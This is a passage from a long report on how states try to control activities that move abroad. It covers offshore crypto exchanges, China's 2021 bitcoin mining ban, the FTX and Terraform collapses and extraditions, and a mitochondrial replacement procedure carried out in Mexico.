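Binance also needs American help. In October 2026 North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from it. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) describes a court action to recover over $1.1 billion of that, part of a wider government effort to help the company get its money back. A company that wants a government's police and courts to protect its property can't easily treat that government as an enemy.

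### A way back for offshore exchanges

American regulators have begun to offer exchanges a legal way into the market, as Britain did for the bookmakers in Gibraltar. OKX opened a new American service in April 2025, two months after its guilty plea.

In August 2025 the CFTC issued an advisory reminding foreign exchanges that they could register to serve American traders directly if a regulator in their own country already supervised them. The agency's acting chairman, Caroline Pham, said American companies that had been forced abroad "now have a path back to U.S. markets", according to Mondo Visione's *Acting CFTC Chairman Pham Announces FBOT Advisory To Provide Regulatory Clarity* (2025). But Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Staff Issues Advisory on Foreign Boards of Trade Registration* (2025) describes the advisory as reaffirming a longstanding system.

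The larger change concerned perpetual contracts, which BitMEX had pioneered. The CFTC had treated them as swaps, and the cost of complying with its swap rules helped keep the business offshore. In March 2026 the CFTC's new chairman, Michael Selig, said the United States needed to win back trading that had moved to Asia, Europe and the Bahamas, according to Bloomberg's *US Crypto-Linked Perpetual Futures Coming Soon, CFTC Chair Says* (2026).

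On May 29 the CFTC approved a bitcoin perpetual, a contract with no expiry date, on the American exchange Kalshi. It classed the contract as a future, which brings lighter duties for dealers. The same day, its staff let Coinbase Financial Markets, a registered American broker, give customers access to perpetuals on Deribit, an exchange that has the same owner and is supervised by a Dubai regulator. Ordinary Americans could then lawfully trade on an offshore platform through a broker that the CFTC can inspect and punish. CLS Blue Sky Blog notes that the staff could withdraw this permission and that a court might reject the classification of perpetuals as futures.

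This means that part of the trade came back because the customers' home country changed its rule, which a count of exchanges that eventually "complied" would not show. The change doesn't vindicate BitMEX, because the CFTC had penalised it for operating without registration, which offshore exchanges still need to deal with Americans directly.

Binance.US has also applied to offer derivatives. In November 2026 it said the CFTC had found its application materially complete, but the agency had not approved it (The Defiant, *Binance.US Says Perps Bid Clears CFTC Completeness Check*, 2026). The same month, Selig set out two licensing routes for Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain (a ledger shared across many computers). He refused to give it a special exemption (Stephanie, *CFTC chair outlines two paths for Hyperliquid’s US entry*, 2026). Either route requires a company or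 person to apply for the licence and answer for what happens on the exchange.

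## Bitcoin mining machines after China's 2021 ban

The bitcoin miners who left China in 2021 had to move warehouses full of machines, while the exchanges that left in 2017 could move by registering a company elsewhere and renting new servers.

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that race to guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the winner receives new bitcoin. The machines use so much electricity that miners look for the cheapest power. Anyone can use public data to estimate the total computing power in the race, called the hash rate. It is measured in exahashes per second (EH/s), and one exahash is a billion billion guesses.

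### How the provinces closed the mines

On May 21, 2021, a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for efforts to "combat mining and trading of bitcoin". The State Council's *Vice-premier calls on preventing financial risks* (2021) includes the phrase near the end of a long list of financial priorities and mentions no deadline or penalty. The central government had discouraged mining for years, but officials in some remote areas had welcomed the revenue, according to Fortune (2021).

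The provinces acted quickly. Within a week, one region had proposed tough penalties for mining companies, shortly after opening a platform where the public could report them, according to Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 27 May 2021* (2021). Qinghai, Yunnan and Inner Mongolia moved against miners before Sichuan did in June. Hong Kong Free Press' *Bitcoin dives as China widens crackdown on crypto mining* (2021) reports that Sichuan ordered 26 mines to close. China Daily's *Sichuan targets virtual currency mining* (2021) describes them as suspected mines that would be closed once officials confirmed they were mines. Sichuan has abundant hydropower, so the campaign evidently had aims beyond cutting coal use.

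National rules followed in September, when most of the visible mines had already closed. China's planning agency banned new mining projects and forbade power companies to supply miners, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). It also added the ban on new projects to the criteria for judging local governments' energy saving, which gave local officials a reason to stop protecting miners. In November the agency turned to industrial-scale mining and state-owned bodies, according to Ouyang's *China to tighten virtual currency mining regulation* (2021). The next year, Shanghai's economic and planning commissions told the city's data centre operators to check their sites for mining and sign a pledge not to take part. Operators that broke the pledge faced higher electricity prices and a mark against their credit record.

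Several of these rules targeted the miners' suppliers. A miner can hide behind a shell company, but the machines still need a large, constant supply of power.

### Five weeks down, six months back

The hash rate reached its low of 57.47 EH/s on June 27, 37 days after the State Council committee's statement, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). *SoK* (2022), a survey of how decentralised cryptocurrencies are, reports a 65% drop in one month, from 197 to 68 EH/s, while Rauchs's *Geographic shift* (2021) reports a 38% drop. The 38% figure is probably based on monthly averages, which are more reliable here because analysts infer the hash rate from how quickly miners find answers, and luck makes this vary a lot from day to day.

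By mid-October 2021, Bitcoin's total hashrate was still about 15% below its peak, according to the blog post *The Great Mining Migration* (2021). It reached 193.64 EH/s on December 21, almost its level before the ban, just under six months after its low point. In February 2022 it set a record of 248.11 EH/s.

The network's computing power, or hash rate, would probably have recovered eventually even if no machines had left China. The network issues new bitcoin at a roughly fixed rate, however many miners take part. If a ban removes 40% of the hash rate, each remaining miner's share of the total, and therefore its income in bitcoin, rises by two-thirds. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that this draws in more machines until the extra profit disappears. The hash rate should recover unless the ban permanently lowers bitcoin's price or manufacturers can't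 build new machines fast enough.

### Tracing the machines

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated the machines' locations using data from mining pools, whose members combine their computing power and share the rewards. A pool's operator can see the internet address each member connects from. Up to four pools at a time gave the researchers totals by country, which covered 32% to 38% of the world's hash rate. The researchers assumed that the rest was distributed in the same way.

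| Country | September 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |
| Germany and Ireland | – | – | 9.2% | 5.0% |

China's share of Bitcoin mining had fallen a long way before the ban, although news reports in June 2021 still put it at nearly 80%. Part of the fall came from faster growth elsewhere rather than from machines leaving China.

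Estimates of where mining takes place can be wrong because miners can disguise their location with a VPN or a proxy, a server that relays their traffic. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance knows of no significant mining in Germany or Ireland, yet the two countries together appeared to have 9.2% of the world's hash rate in August 2021. If all those machines had been in China, its share that month would have been about 9% instead of the reported zero.

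China's reported share then jumped from zero to 22.3% in a single month, September. The researchers doubt that miners could have found or built that many hidden sites so quickly. They think many had kept running behind foreign proxies and later felt safe enough to use Chinese ones.

Still, a VPN can't hide a fall in the worldwide hash rate. China had about 44% of the hash rate in May, and the worldwide total fell by 38%, so most of the Chinese machines must have stopped.

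Many machines probably restarted without leaving China. By January 2022, the country's reported computing power was about 40 EH/s, compared with 70.9 EH/s in May 2021. More than half of the lost computing power had returned, although some of it may have come from newer machines.

Other machines clearly left China. Trucks full of them crossed into Kazakhstan, where mining companies were flooded with calls from owners looking for space, according to *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023). Some Chinese owners sold their machines instead, and the trade in them boomed in Kazakhstan.

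For the United States, the best evidence is that hash rate growth rose from about 2 EH/s a month in the first half of 2021 to about 8 EH/s a month between June and August. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, since American companies were already expanding and mining had just become more profitable.

Russia's hash rate fell from 13.56 to 8.74 EH/s between August and January, even though its plentiful energy and border with China had made it look like a natural destination. The Cambridge researchers suggest that the Russian central bank's campaign to outlaw mining deterred investors.

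### Why it took months

Chinese miners already had experience moving their machines before the 2021 ban. Each year they took them to Sichuan for cheap hydropower in the rainy season and back to Xinjiang, which relies mainly on coal, in the dry season. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that during the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

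Moving abroad was slower, partly because of shipping. *The Great Mining Migration* links the gradual recovery to containers of machines reaching their destinations. Finding somewhere to plug the machines in was probably the harder problem. Trucks could reach Kazakhstan much sooner than ships could reach Texas, but owners who took their machines to Kazakhstan still had to ask around for space. Ten thousand machines drawing 3 kilowatts each need 30 megawatts around the clock, about as much as 25,000 American homes. Their owner needs a building with cooling, a grid connection that can carry the load, and a contract with a power company, all of which the seasonal migrants already had at both ends.

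The United States had spare hosting space and fairly cheap power, and some states passed favourable laws. At the end of 2021, Georgia had about 31% of American mining, and Texas and Kentucky about 11% each. Mining sites are also simpler to build than AI data centres, so the months miners took to relocate are not a direct estimate of how long moving an AI project would take.

### Kazakhstan changes its mind

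Kazakhstan's hash rate peaked at 27.31 EH/s in October 2021, about four months after the Chinese shutdowns. Repeated power cuts late that year and a week-long internet shutdown in January 2022 forced miners to suspend work. The government raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners.

The third-quarter *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (Philpot, 2026) lists further limits that Kazakhstan then imposed: electricity rationing, a requirement to sell coins through Astana's international financial centre, and a crackdown on illegal operators. By mid-2026 the country had about 15 EH/s, or 1.6% of the world total, and had dropped out of the top ten. It has since changed its policy again, with a decree that offers miners tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining.

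Kazakhstan's reversal did little to help China. Kazakhstan was protecting its own grid, and by then miners could go to the United States. A host state's reversal helps the home state only if the people who moved there have no better place to go.

Other hosts have set limits for similar reasons. Ethiopia stopped issuing new mining permits in mid-2025 because its grid was strained, but its hash rate kept rising into early 2026 as companies finished sites it had already approved. Norway began opposing new mining sites the same year. Malaysian authorities seized 75,578 machines between 2022 and May 2026, according to ChinaTechNews' *Malaysia seized 75,000 mining rigs. The grid wars are real* (2026), but they were targeting electricity theft, not mining itself.

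Venezuela reaffirmed a complete ban in May 2026, but its hash rate still rose. The state does most of the country's mining, so in practice the ban applies to private miners.

### Mining returns to China

Cambridge's map stops in January 2022. Most figures since then come from Hashrate Index, a data service owned by Luxor, which sells equipment and services to miners. According to its *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026), Hashrate Index combines data from mining pools, machine sales and the software that miners install. Hidden mining is hard to count by any method, so these figures are rough estimates.

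| Period | China's hash rate | Share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 145 EH/s | 14.1% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 125 EH/s | 11.7% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 120 EH/s | About 12% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 115 EH/s | 12.2% |

China ranks third, behind the United States with 36.7% and Russia with 17.2%. In a University of Cambridge survey of 49 mining companies, by contrast, 75.4% of reported activity was in the United States. But the survey relied on companies volunteering information, and anyone mining illegally in China had good reason not to reply.

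Sales figures also suggest that bitcoin mining in China has revived. The machine maker Canaan earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024 (Spirkovski, *China's Underground Bitcoin Mining Rebounds to 14% of Global Hashrate Despite Ban*), though some Chinese buyers may have shipped their machines abroad. LexisNexis' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* attributes the return to cheap electricity and a boom in data centres in energy-rich provinces.

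Much of the hidden mining seems to be in Xinjiang, a huge and thinly populated region. In October 2025, TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) described brokers shipping large batches of machines there and mentioned unconfirmed rumours that the authorities had seized hundreds of thousands of machines. That December, shutdowns in Xinjiang took about 400,000 machines offline, according to Philpot's first-quarter update (2026).

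The December shutdowns probably explain most of the fall from 145 to 125 EH/s, because the worldwide total was rising at the time. Philpot also attributes the later decline to enforcement in Xinjiang, but the evidence for that is weaker. Bitcoin's price had halved since October 2025, and miners everywhere were switching off older machines. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, China's hash rate fell by about 4% while the world's fell by 6%.

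### What China gained

China shut down most of its Bitcoin mining industry, then the world's largest, in about five weeks. Judged by mining inside China, this was a faster result than any other state in these cases got when it tried to stop an activity. But the central government had tolerated the industry for years, so the delay is much longer if counted from when officials first objected.

The ban reduced mining worldwide for no more than a few months. China may have been able to do more by limiting the manufacture or export of mining machines, because the four companies that made most of them were all based there, as *SoK* points out. Xinhua's summary of the September rules mentions no such limits. China wanted to save energy and cut emissions at home, and it only needed the machines to leave the country for that. But the Cambridge researchers cite a study by de Vries and colleagues which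 found that the ban increased bitcoin's environmental footprint.

Even within China, the ban's effect didn't last. Hidden miners there now have about 115 EH/s, some 60% more than the country's whole mining industry had in May 2021, just before it was shut down. China's share of the global hash rate is much smaller only because mining has grown nearly sixfold worldwide. Newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity, so mining's power use in China has grown by less than the hash rate and may even have fallen.

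## FTX, Terraform and the contest over who tries and who is paid

Binance still had enough money to pay for a settlement when it pleaded guilty. FTX and Terraform, two other crypto companies that had based themselves abroad, collapsed in 2022. More than one country then claimed the same founder or the same money, so someone had to decide which court would try each founder and which would distribute the remaining money.

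### An exchange in the Bahamas and a coin from Singapore

Sam Bankman-Fried, an American, founded the crypto exchange FTX in 2019. Its main company, FTX Trading, was Antiguan, and its managers worked in Hong Kong until they began moving to the Bahamas in mid-2021. The *First Interim Report and Accounts of the Provisional Liquidators* (2023) for FTX Digital Markets explains that the group wanted clear rules for digital assets, which the Bahamas had just adopted. Around the same time, Hong Kong and China introduced measures that some people thought would push exchanges out.

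Bankman-Fried also controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research. *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (Parker, 2026), the appeals court's opinion in the criminal case, describes how he sent Alameda billions of dollars of FTX customers' money while telling customers it was safe. The money covered Alameda's losses and paid for investments, property and political donations. On November 2, 2022, a news site published Alameda's balance sheet, and customers rushed to withdraw their money. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11.

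Do Kwon, a South Korean, co-founded Terraform in 2018 as a Singapore company. South Korea had banned coin offerings in September 2017, the same month as China. The ban gave Korean founders a good reason to register abroad, though that doesn't prove Kwon did so to avoid it.

Terraform's main product, TerraUSD, was a digital coin meant to be worth $1. No dollars backed it, but a holder could always swap one TerraUSD for $1 worth of another Terraform coin, Luna. Each swap created new Luna, a fiftieth of a coin when Luna traded at $50 and 20 coins when it traded at 5 cents. In May 2022 holders rushed to get out of TerraUSD, the swaps created so much Luna that its price fell further, and both coins crashed.

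Investors lost more than $40 billion, according to *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). Kwon had known about the weakness for a year. When TerraUSD fell below 92 cents in May 2021, he arranged for a trading firm to buy large amounts of it, then told the public that the software had restored the price by itself.

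### Two courts and one bankrupt exchange

When a company goes bankrupt, a court normally gathers its assets and pays its creditors in a fixed order. In a cross-border insolvency, the company has assets and creditors in several countries, and more than one court can claim the authority to do this.

The Bahamas acted first, on November 10, when its Securities Commission suspended the licence of FTX Digital Markets, the Bahamian subsidiary that employed FTX's top managers. The same day, the country's Supreme Court appointed a provisional liquidator, who secures a company's assets while the court decides its future. The next day Bankman-Fried handed control of most of the group to John Ray, a restructuring specialist. FTX Trading and 133 affiliates then entered Chapter 11 in Delaware, an American procedure that lets a bankrupt company manage its own assets under a judge's supervision. FTX Trading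 was an Antiguan company, but American law lets any company with property in the United States use the procedure.

Both courts had a reasonable claim. The Bahamas had licensed the subsidiary, and the people who ran the exchange were based there. In May 2022 FTX had changed its terms of service to name the subsidiary as the provider of most services, so the liquidators believed many customers had claims against it. But the subsidiary belonged to FTX Trading, which had run the exchange before the move and was now in the Delaware case.

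FTX's own records couldn't settle the matter. Its software didn't assign customers to a particular company, and it mixed their money in the same bank accounts and digital wallets. The assets were just as scattered by early 2023:

| Asset | Amount | Who controlled it |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidiary's cash in American banks | $143.2 million | US Justice Department |
| Subsidiary's other cash | About $76 million | Bahamian liquidators, with most of it still on its way to them |
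| Coins that FTX's founders transferred on November 12 | – | Bahamian Securities Commission |
| Other coins | – | Apparently the American side |
| Tether, a coin tied to the dollar | $46.7 million | Frozen by its issuer |
| 52 properties in the Bahamas | $255.4 million at purchase | Mostly a company in the Delaware case |

Hackers had taken another $323 million in coins around November 12.

The Bahamian subsidiary had paid for the properties, a sister company now in the Delaware case held title to most of them, and the buildings were in the Bahamas.

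The American side also controlled the group's computer systems and cut off many of the subsidiary's employees from them, so the liquidators had to piece together its records from copies on staff computers. They couldn't collect the cash in American banks until an American court recognised the Bahamian case under Chapter 15, the part of the bankruptcy code that deals with foreign insolvencies. The American side opposed recognition, and in late December, while the liquidators were waiting, the Justice Department seized the money.

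### A truce, a lawsuit and a settlement

On January 6, 2023, the two sides agreed to recognise each other's cases and share information, according to the court filings behind the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *Order (A) Approving the Cooperation Agreement* (2023). The liquidators would recover assets in the subsidiary's name and manage the sale of the properties, subject to the American side's approval. The American side would recover nearly everything else.

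The agreement got the Bahamian case recognised in the United States that February. But it left open who owned the exchange and its customers' money, and each side kept the right to ask its own court to decide. In March the American side sued the subsidiary, seeking a ruling that the subsidiary owned none of the disputed coins, cash, software or customer data. The subsidiary responded with claims of more than $9 billion.

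The largest of these, for about $7.7 billion, was probably inflated. It roughly matches what the subsidiary's customer accounts had paid to companies on the American side, but those companies had also paid about $4.1 billion into the same accounts.

The Delaware judge sent the parties to mediation in July, and they settled on December 19, 2023. Under the settlement, described in FTX Trading's *Debtors' Motion for Entry of an Order Authorizing and Approving the Debtors'* (2024), the two sides would drop their claims against each other and pool their assets for the exchange's customers. Each customer could claim in either country's process but not both, and would receive substantially the same proportion of the claim at about the same time either way.

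Suppose two bankrupt affiliates each owe 1,000 customers $100 apiece. One has $80,000 left and the other has $20,000. If each court pays only its own affiliate's customers, one group gets $80 each and the other gets $20, and every customer has a reason to dispute which company held the account. If the courts pool the money, everyone gets $50.

In the motion, the American side conceded that it might win in Delaware and still fail to get the ruling enforced promptly in the Bahamas. It was asking a judge to approve a settlement, so it had reason to stress the risks of litigation. But the point is sound, because a Delaware judge can't send officers to take over a Bahamian apartment block. The settlement took full effect with FTX's bankruptcy plan in January 2025, and payments to customers began the next month, more than two years after the collapse. The plan valued coins at their November 2022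 prices, so customers missed the market's later recovery.

### Nine days from arrest to New York

The criminal case moved much faster. Bahamian police arrested Bankman-Fried at the request of the United States on December 12, 2022, one month after the bankruptcy. A magistrate refused him bail. He first said he would fight extradition, but agreed to it after about a week in a Bahamian prison. American agents flew him to New York on December 21.

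The Bahamas had little reason to protect Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX had embarrassed a government that had courted the crypto industry, and the Bahamian regulator had already moved to wind up the local FTX company. The Bahamian authorities were investigating FTX too, but they let the United States try him first.

### Charges that extradition did not cover

Extradition came with a condition that later prevented prosecutors from pursuing some of their charges. Under the rule of specialty, a country may try an extradited person only for the offences for which he was surrendered, unless the surrendering country agrees to more. Without this rule, a government could request someone's extradition for fraud and then prosecute him for a political offence that would never have justified it.

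The rule still allows prosecutors to revise a case. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, prosecutors twice changed the indictment of Roger Ng, a former Goldman Sachs banker, after Malaysia extradited him. The trial judge allowed the changes because they only added factual details to the same charges.

In Bankman-Fried's case they added whole new offences:

- December 2022: the indictment contains eight charges when the Bahamas surrenders him.
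- February and March 2023: prosecutors add five more, including conspiracies to commit bank fraud and to bribe Chinese officials.
- June 2023: a Bahamian judge lets Bankman-Fried contest any consent to the new charges. Prosecutors agree to leave all five for a separate trial.
- July 2023: prosecutors drop one of the original eight, on illegal campaign donations, after the Bahamas says it did not extradite him for that offence.
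- October 2023: the trial begins on the remaining seven charges.
- December 2023: prosecutors abandon the second trial, a month after the jury convicts him on all seven.

The specialty rule made little difference to the outcome. It limited the charges but did not exclude evidence relevant to them, so jurors still heard that customers' money had paid for political donations. The seven charges were also serious enough to support a very long sentence. The rule would matter much more if a host state agreed to extradite someone only for a minor offence.

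### Bankman-Fried's sentence, appeal and pardon request

In March 2024 the trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11.02 billion. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) lists losses of $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, which add up to about the same amount. The forfeiture order doesn't show how much the government collected, because American courts can order people to forfeit money they no longer have.

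Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that Kaplan had wrongly kept him from showing that FTX's investments would eventually have repaid everyone. The appeals court rejected this argument on June 12, 2026, holding that the fraud was complete once he had taken customers' money by deception, whether or not he meant to return it. A judge has also refused him a new trial, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

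Bankman-Fried applied for a presidential pardon the same week he lost his appeal, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). President Trump had already pardoned the founders of Binance and BitMEX, but unlike Bankman-Fried, none of them had been convicted of defrauding customers.

### Kwon's search for protection

Kwon had left South Korea for Singapore before his coins crashed. He said publicly that he was cooperating fully with investigators, but in a recorded conversation in August 2022 he told an associate that he was seeking "political protection" from several countries and was "pretty comfortable" that none would extradite him.

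South Korea issued a warrant for his arrest in September 2022. He had already left Singapore by then, and he spent months on the run. On March 23, 2023, police at the airport in Podgorica, Montenegro, caught him with a false Costa Rican passport as he prepared to board a flight to Dubai. American prosecutors announced fraud charges the same day.

Kwon was now in a third country, which had to choose which of two others to extradite him to, whereas the BetOnSports chief executive had been arrested in the United States while changing planes.

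### Two requests in Montenegro

South Korea and the United States both asked Montenegro to extradite Kwon. The European Convention on Extradition, which Montenegro and South Korea have joined, requires a state with competing requests to consider all the circumstances. These include how serious the alleged offences are, where they took place, which request came first, the person's nationality, and whether the country that receives him could later extradite him to the other. The convention doesn't set how much weight each factor should get.

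Kwon was a Korean citizen and many of his victims were Korean, but he also had American victims, and the United States had a broad fraud case against him. He opposed extradition to the United States and preferred South Korea, where lawyers generally expected a shorter sentence.

Montenegrin judges disagreed about the choice itself and about who should make it:

| Date | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
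| February 2024 | High Court in Podgorica | United States |
| March 2024 | Appeals court sends the case back, and the High Court changes its ruling | South Korea |
| April 2024 | Supreme Court annuls the ruling | Undecided |
| August 2024 | Appeals court approves extradition again | South Korea |
| September 2024 | Supreme Court annuls that ruling and leaves the choice to the justice minister | Undecided |
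| December 2024 | Constitutional Court rejects Kwon's complaint, and the minister decides | United States |

The appeals court favoured South Korea in March partly because it found that the Korean request had arrived first. The Supreme Court held that judges could rule on whether the legal conditions for extradition were met, but that the minister had to choose the country.

That gave politics a larger role. In late 2023, well before the courts had finished, an earlier justice minister had called the United States Montenegro's most important foreign policy partner. The minister who chose the United States said most of the legal criteria favored it. Both considerations may have influenced the decision, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more. Montenegro handed Kwon over on December 31, 2024.

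### Fifteen years, and what South Korea still claims

In August 2025 Kwon pleaded guilty to wire fraud and one count of conspiracy. Prosecutors had agreed to ask for no more than 12 years. On December 11 Judge Paul Engelmayer sentenced Kwon to 15 years for what the judge called an "epic fraud" (Reuters, *TerraUSD creator Do Kwon sentenced to 15 years over $40 billion crypto*, 2025).

The judge also ordered Kwon to forfeit a little over $19 million, less than 5 cents for every $100 that investors lost. Terraform had filed for bankruptcy in Delaware in January 2024 and expected to pay its creditors between about $185 million and $442 million. Most of the $40 billion loss was the market value of coins that nobody would buy any more, so even a fast-acting court could not have recovered it. FTX's managers, by contrast, had bought investments and property that their successors could sell.

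Kwon still faces fraud charges in South Korea, according to Bloomberg Law's *Do Kwon Gets 15 Years for $40 Billion Terraform Fraud* (2025), and could receive up to 40 years there. International law doesn't generally prevent two countries from prosecuting the same conduct. Under the plea deal, U.S. prosecutors will not oppose a request from Kwon to serve the second half of his U.S. sentence abroad, which could put him in a Korean prison in the early 2030s.

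South Korea also pursued the case without Kwon where it could. In April 2023, a month after his arrest, it charged Terraform's other founder, Daniel Shin.

### Why one transfer took nine days and the other 21 months

| | Bankman-Fried | Kwon |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the conduct | 2019 | 2018 |
| Collapse of the business | November 2022 | May 2022 |
| Arrest | December 2022, after about 3½ years | March 2023, after about 5 years |
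| Time from collapse to arrest | 1 month | 10 months |
| Time from arrest to American custody | 9 days | 21 months |
| Time from arrest to sentence | 15 months | 33 months |

Kwon's arrest took ten months because he was hiding, not because of competing requests. Bankman-Fried, by contrast, had stayed at a known address in the Bahamas.

After the arrests, the Bahamas had one main extradition request to consider, and Bankman-Fried soon consented. Montenegro had two requests for Kwon, who appealed repeatedly, and there was a dispute over whether judges or the minister should choose between them. Montenegro also sentenced Kwon to four months in prison over the false passport.

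Some of Kwon's 21 months would have passed even without South Korea's request. PokerStars' founder, whom only the United States wanted, fought extradition from Switzerland and reached New York about seven months after his arrest. On that rough comparison, South Korea's request and the confusion in Montenegro's courts added perhaps a year. This is a guess from a single case, which might have lasted longer if the founder had not dropped his appeal.

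Neither prosecution stopped a working business. FTX had halted crypto withdrawals two days before the Bahamas suspended its licence, and TerraUSD had been nearly worthless for ten months when police caught Kwon. FTX's collapse also made Bankman-Fried much easier to convict. Three of his closest colleagues testified against him under cooperation agreements. The company's new managers had good reason to help investigators, and their lawyers gave prosecutors extensive access to its records. A founder who still ran a healthy company would control its records and pay its staff and lawyers, and could use all of them to resist.

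## Embryo, stem-cell and mitochondrial work done abroad

Crypto exchanges needed customers and banks every day, so states had years to find something they could cut off or seize. A fertility procedure may involve one patient and take a few weeks, and a laboratory can do research for years without selling anything. Rules that depend on where the customer is, like Britain's gambling licences, are of little use against either.

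Doctors and scientists rarely relocate entirely, though. Many keep a clinic, a job or a reputation in their home country and go abroad only for the step that is banned at home.

### How mitochondrial replacement works

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that produce its energy. They have their own DNA, with 37 genes, and children inherit them only from their mothers. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law*, cite a British government estimate that 1 in every 6,500 children has a disease caused by faulty mitochondrial DNA. These diseases range from mild to fatal, and none has a cure.

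Mitochondrial replacement can let a woman with faulty mitochondria have a healthy child who is genetically hers. In the version called maternal spindle transfer, doctors work with two eggs:

- They remove the chromosomes from a healthy donor's egg and leave its mitochondria in place.
- They take the chromosomes out of the mother's egg and put them into the donor's.
- They fertilise the rebuilt egg and transfer the embryo to the mother's womb.

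Newspapers call the result a three-parent baby, although the donor supplies only about 0.1% of the child's DNA. Only a girl will pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children, which later mattered to the lawyers.

Britain made the technique legal in October 2015, but required clinics to have a licence and separate approval for each patient. The lawful route has been slow. Eight babies had been born through a clinic in Newcastle in five years by July 2025, according to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026).

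### The American budget clause

In the United States, a clinic that wants to test a new biological treatment on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects.

Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in its annual spending acts that bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for research in which an embryo is "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification". The law treats any such application as never received, so the 30 days never start.

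The clause blocks the only lawful way to get permission for the procedure, though it doesn't make the procedure a crime. The FDA can't lift the block, however good the evidence becomes. The Niche's *FDA chides US doc who genetically modified human embryo* describes the resulting bind, in which a clinic can't get a licence without trial data and can't lawfully run the trial.

A separate law, the Dickey–Wicker Amendment, bars federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, as *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing* explains. But a privately funded laboratory can still modify embryos that nobody intends to implant. PBS's *U.S. researcher says he's ready to start pregnancies with three-parent embryos* reports that Dieter Egli's team at Columbia University made embryos by mitochondrial replacement and hoped to transfer them to patients. An American team can therefore do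 much of the research at home and needs to go abroad mainly to start a pregnancy.

### From New York to Guadalajara

John Zhang runs the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, which had two branches in Mexico. A Jordanian couple came to him after Leigh syndrome, a mitochondrial disease, killed two of their children, one at eight months and the other at six years.

Zhang's team swapped the chromosomes in New York and fertilised five eggs. Four developed far enough to use, but only one had the normal number of chromosomes. The team froze that embryo, shipped it to the clinic's branch in Guadalajara and transferred it to the mother there. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, she then returned to New York to give birth. The boy was born on April 6, 2016, and the news came out that September.

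Zhang said he went to Mexico because "there are no rules" there. He later compared the method to an iPhone "designed in California and assembled in China", according to *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* (Chan, Palacios-González and Medina Arellano, 2017).

The budget clause probably did not help prompt the trip, although Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano suggest that it did. The birth was in early April 2016, so the transfer must have taken place by about the summer of 2015, several months before the clause took effect. Zhang already had reason to expect difficulty, because the FDA had intervened against a similar technique, but at that point he could still have applied for a trial and had the application considered.

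On April 22, 2016, sixteen days after the birth, he asked the FDA for a meeting about a trial. In the same request, his company promised not to use the technique again in the United States to support procedures abroad until the FDA had authorised a trial. The clause was already in force, and the agency declined.

Zhang nevertheless promoted the technique through a new company, Darwin Life, and offered it to older women with fertility problems as well as to carriers of disease. Gizmodo's *The FDA is cracking down on the doctor* reports that it could cost up to $100,000, with the laboratory work done in the United States and the transfer elsewhere.

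### What the FDA could reach

The FDA wrote to Zhang on August 4, 2017, about two years after the transfer and ten months after the birth became public. FDA (2017) objected to three actions, all taken in the United States or on the way out of it.

| Step | Place | The FDA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Making the embryo | New York | The embryo counted as an unlicensed biological drug, with no authorised trial |
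| Sending it abroad | New York to Guadalajara | No export exemption applied |
| Transferring it to the patient | Guadalajara | Not among the objections |
| Advertising the technique | American websites | Zhang had continued despite his promise |

The export objection closes an obvious loophole. American law lets companies export some unapproved drugs, for example when an authorised trial is under way or the destination is on a list of approved countries. But Zhang had no such trial and had not filed the required paperwork, and Mexico was not on the list.

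The letter imposed no fine but asked Zhang to explain in writing how he would correct the violation and prevent another. He took down Darwin Life's website and said he would comply, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Three-person IVF as an infertility solution has a long way to go*.

So the FDA got a promise of compliance from a doctor it could easily find. Zhang had a clinic in Manhattan to protect, and the agency was still supervising it in June 2022, when it sent him another warning letter. But the FDA had no power over the transfer in Guadalajara, and it sent its earlier letter too late to affect the pregnancy, which had ended sixteen months before.

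Zhang would have avoided the first two objections if he had made the embryo in Mexico too. Perhaps he didn't because his best-equipped laboratory was in New York. According to Gizmodo, he needed both countries because Mexico also had rules that hindered making such an embryo.

### The argument over whether Zhang broke the law

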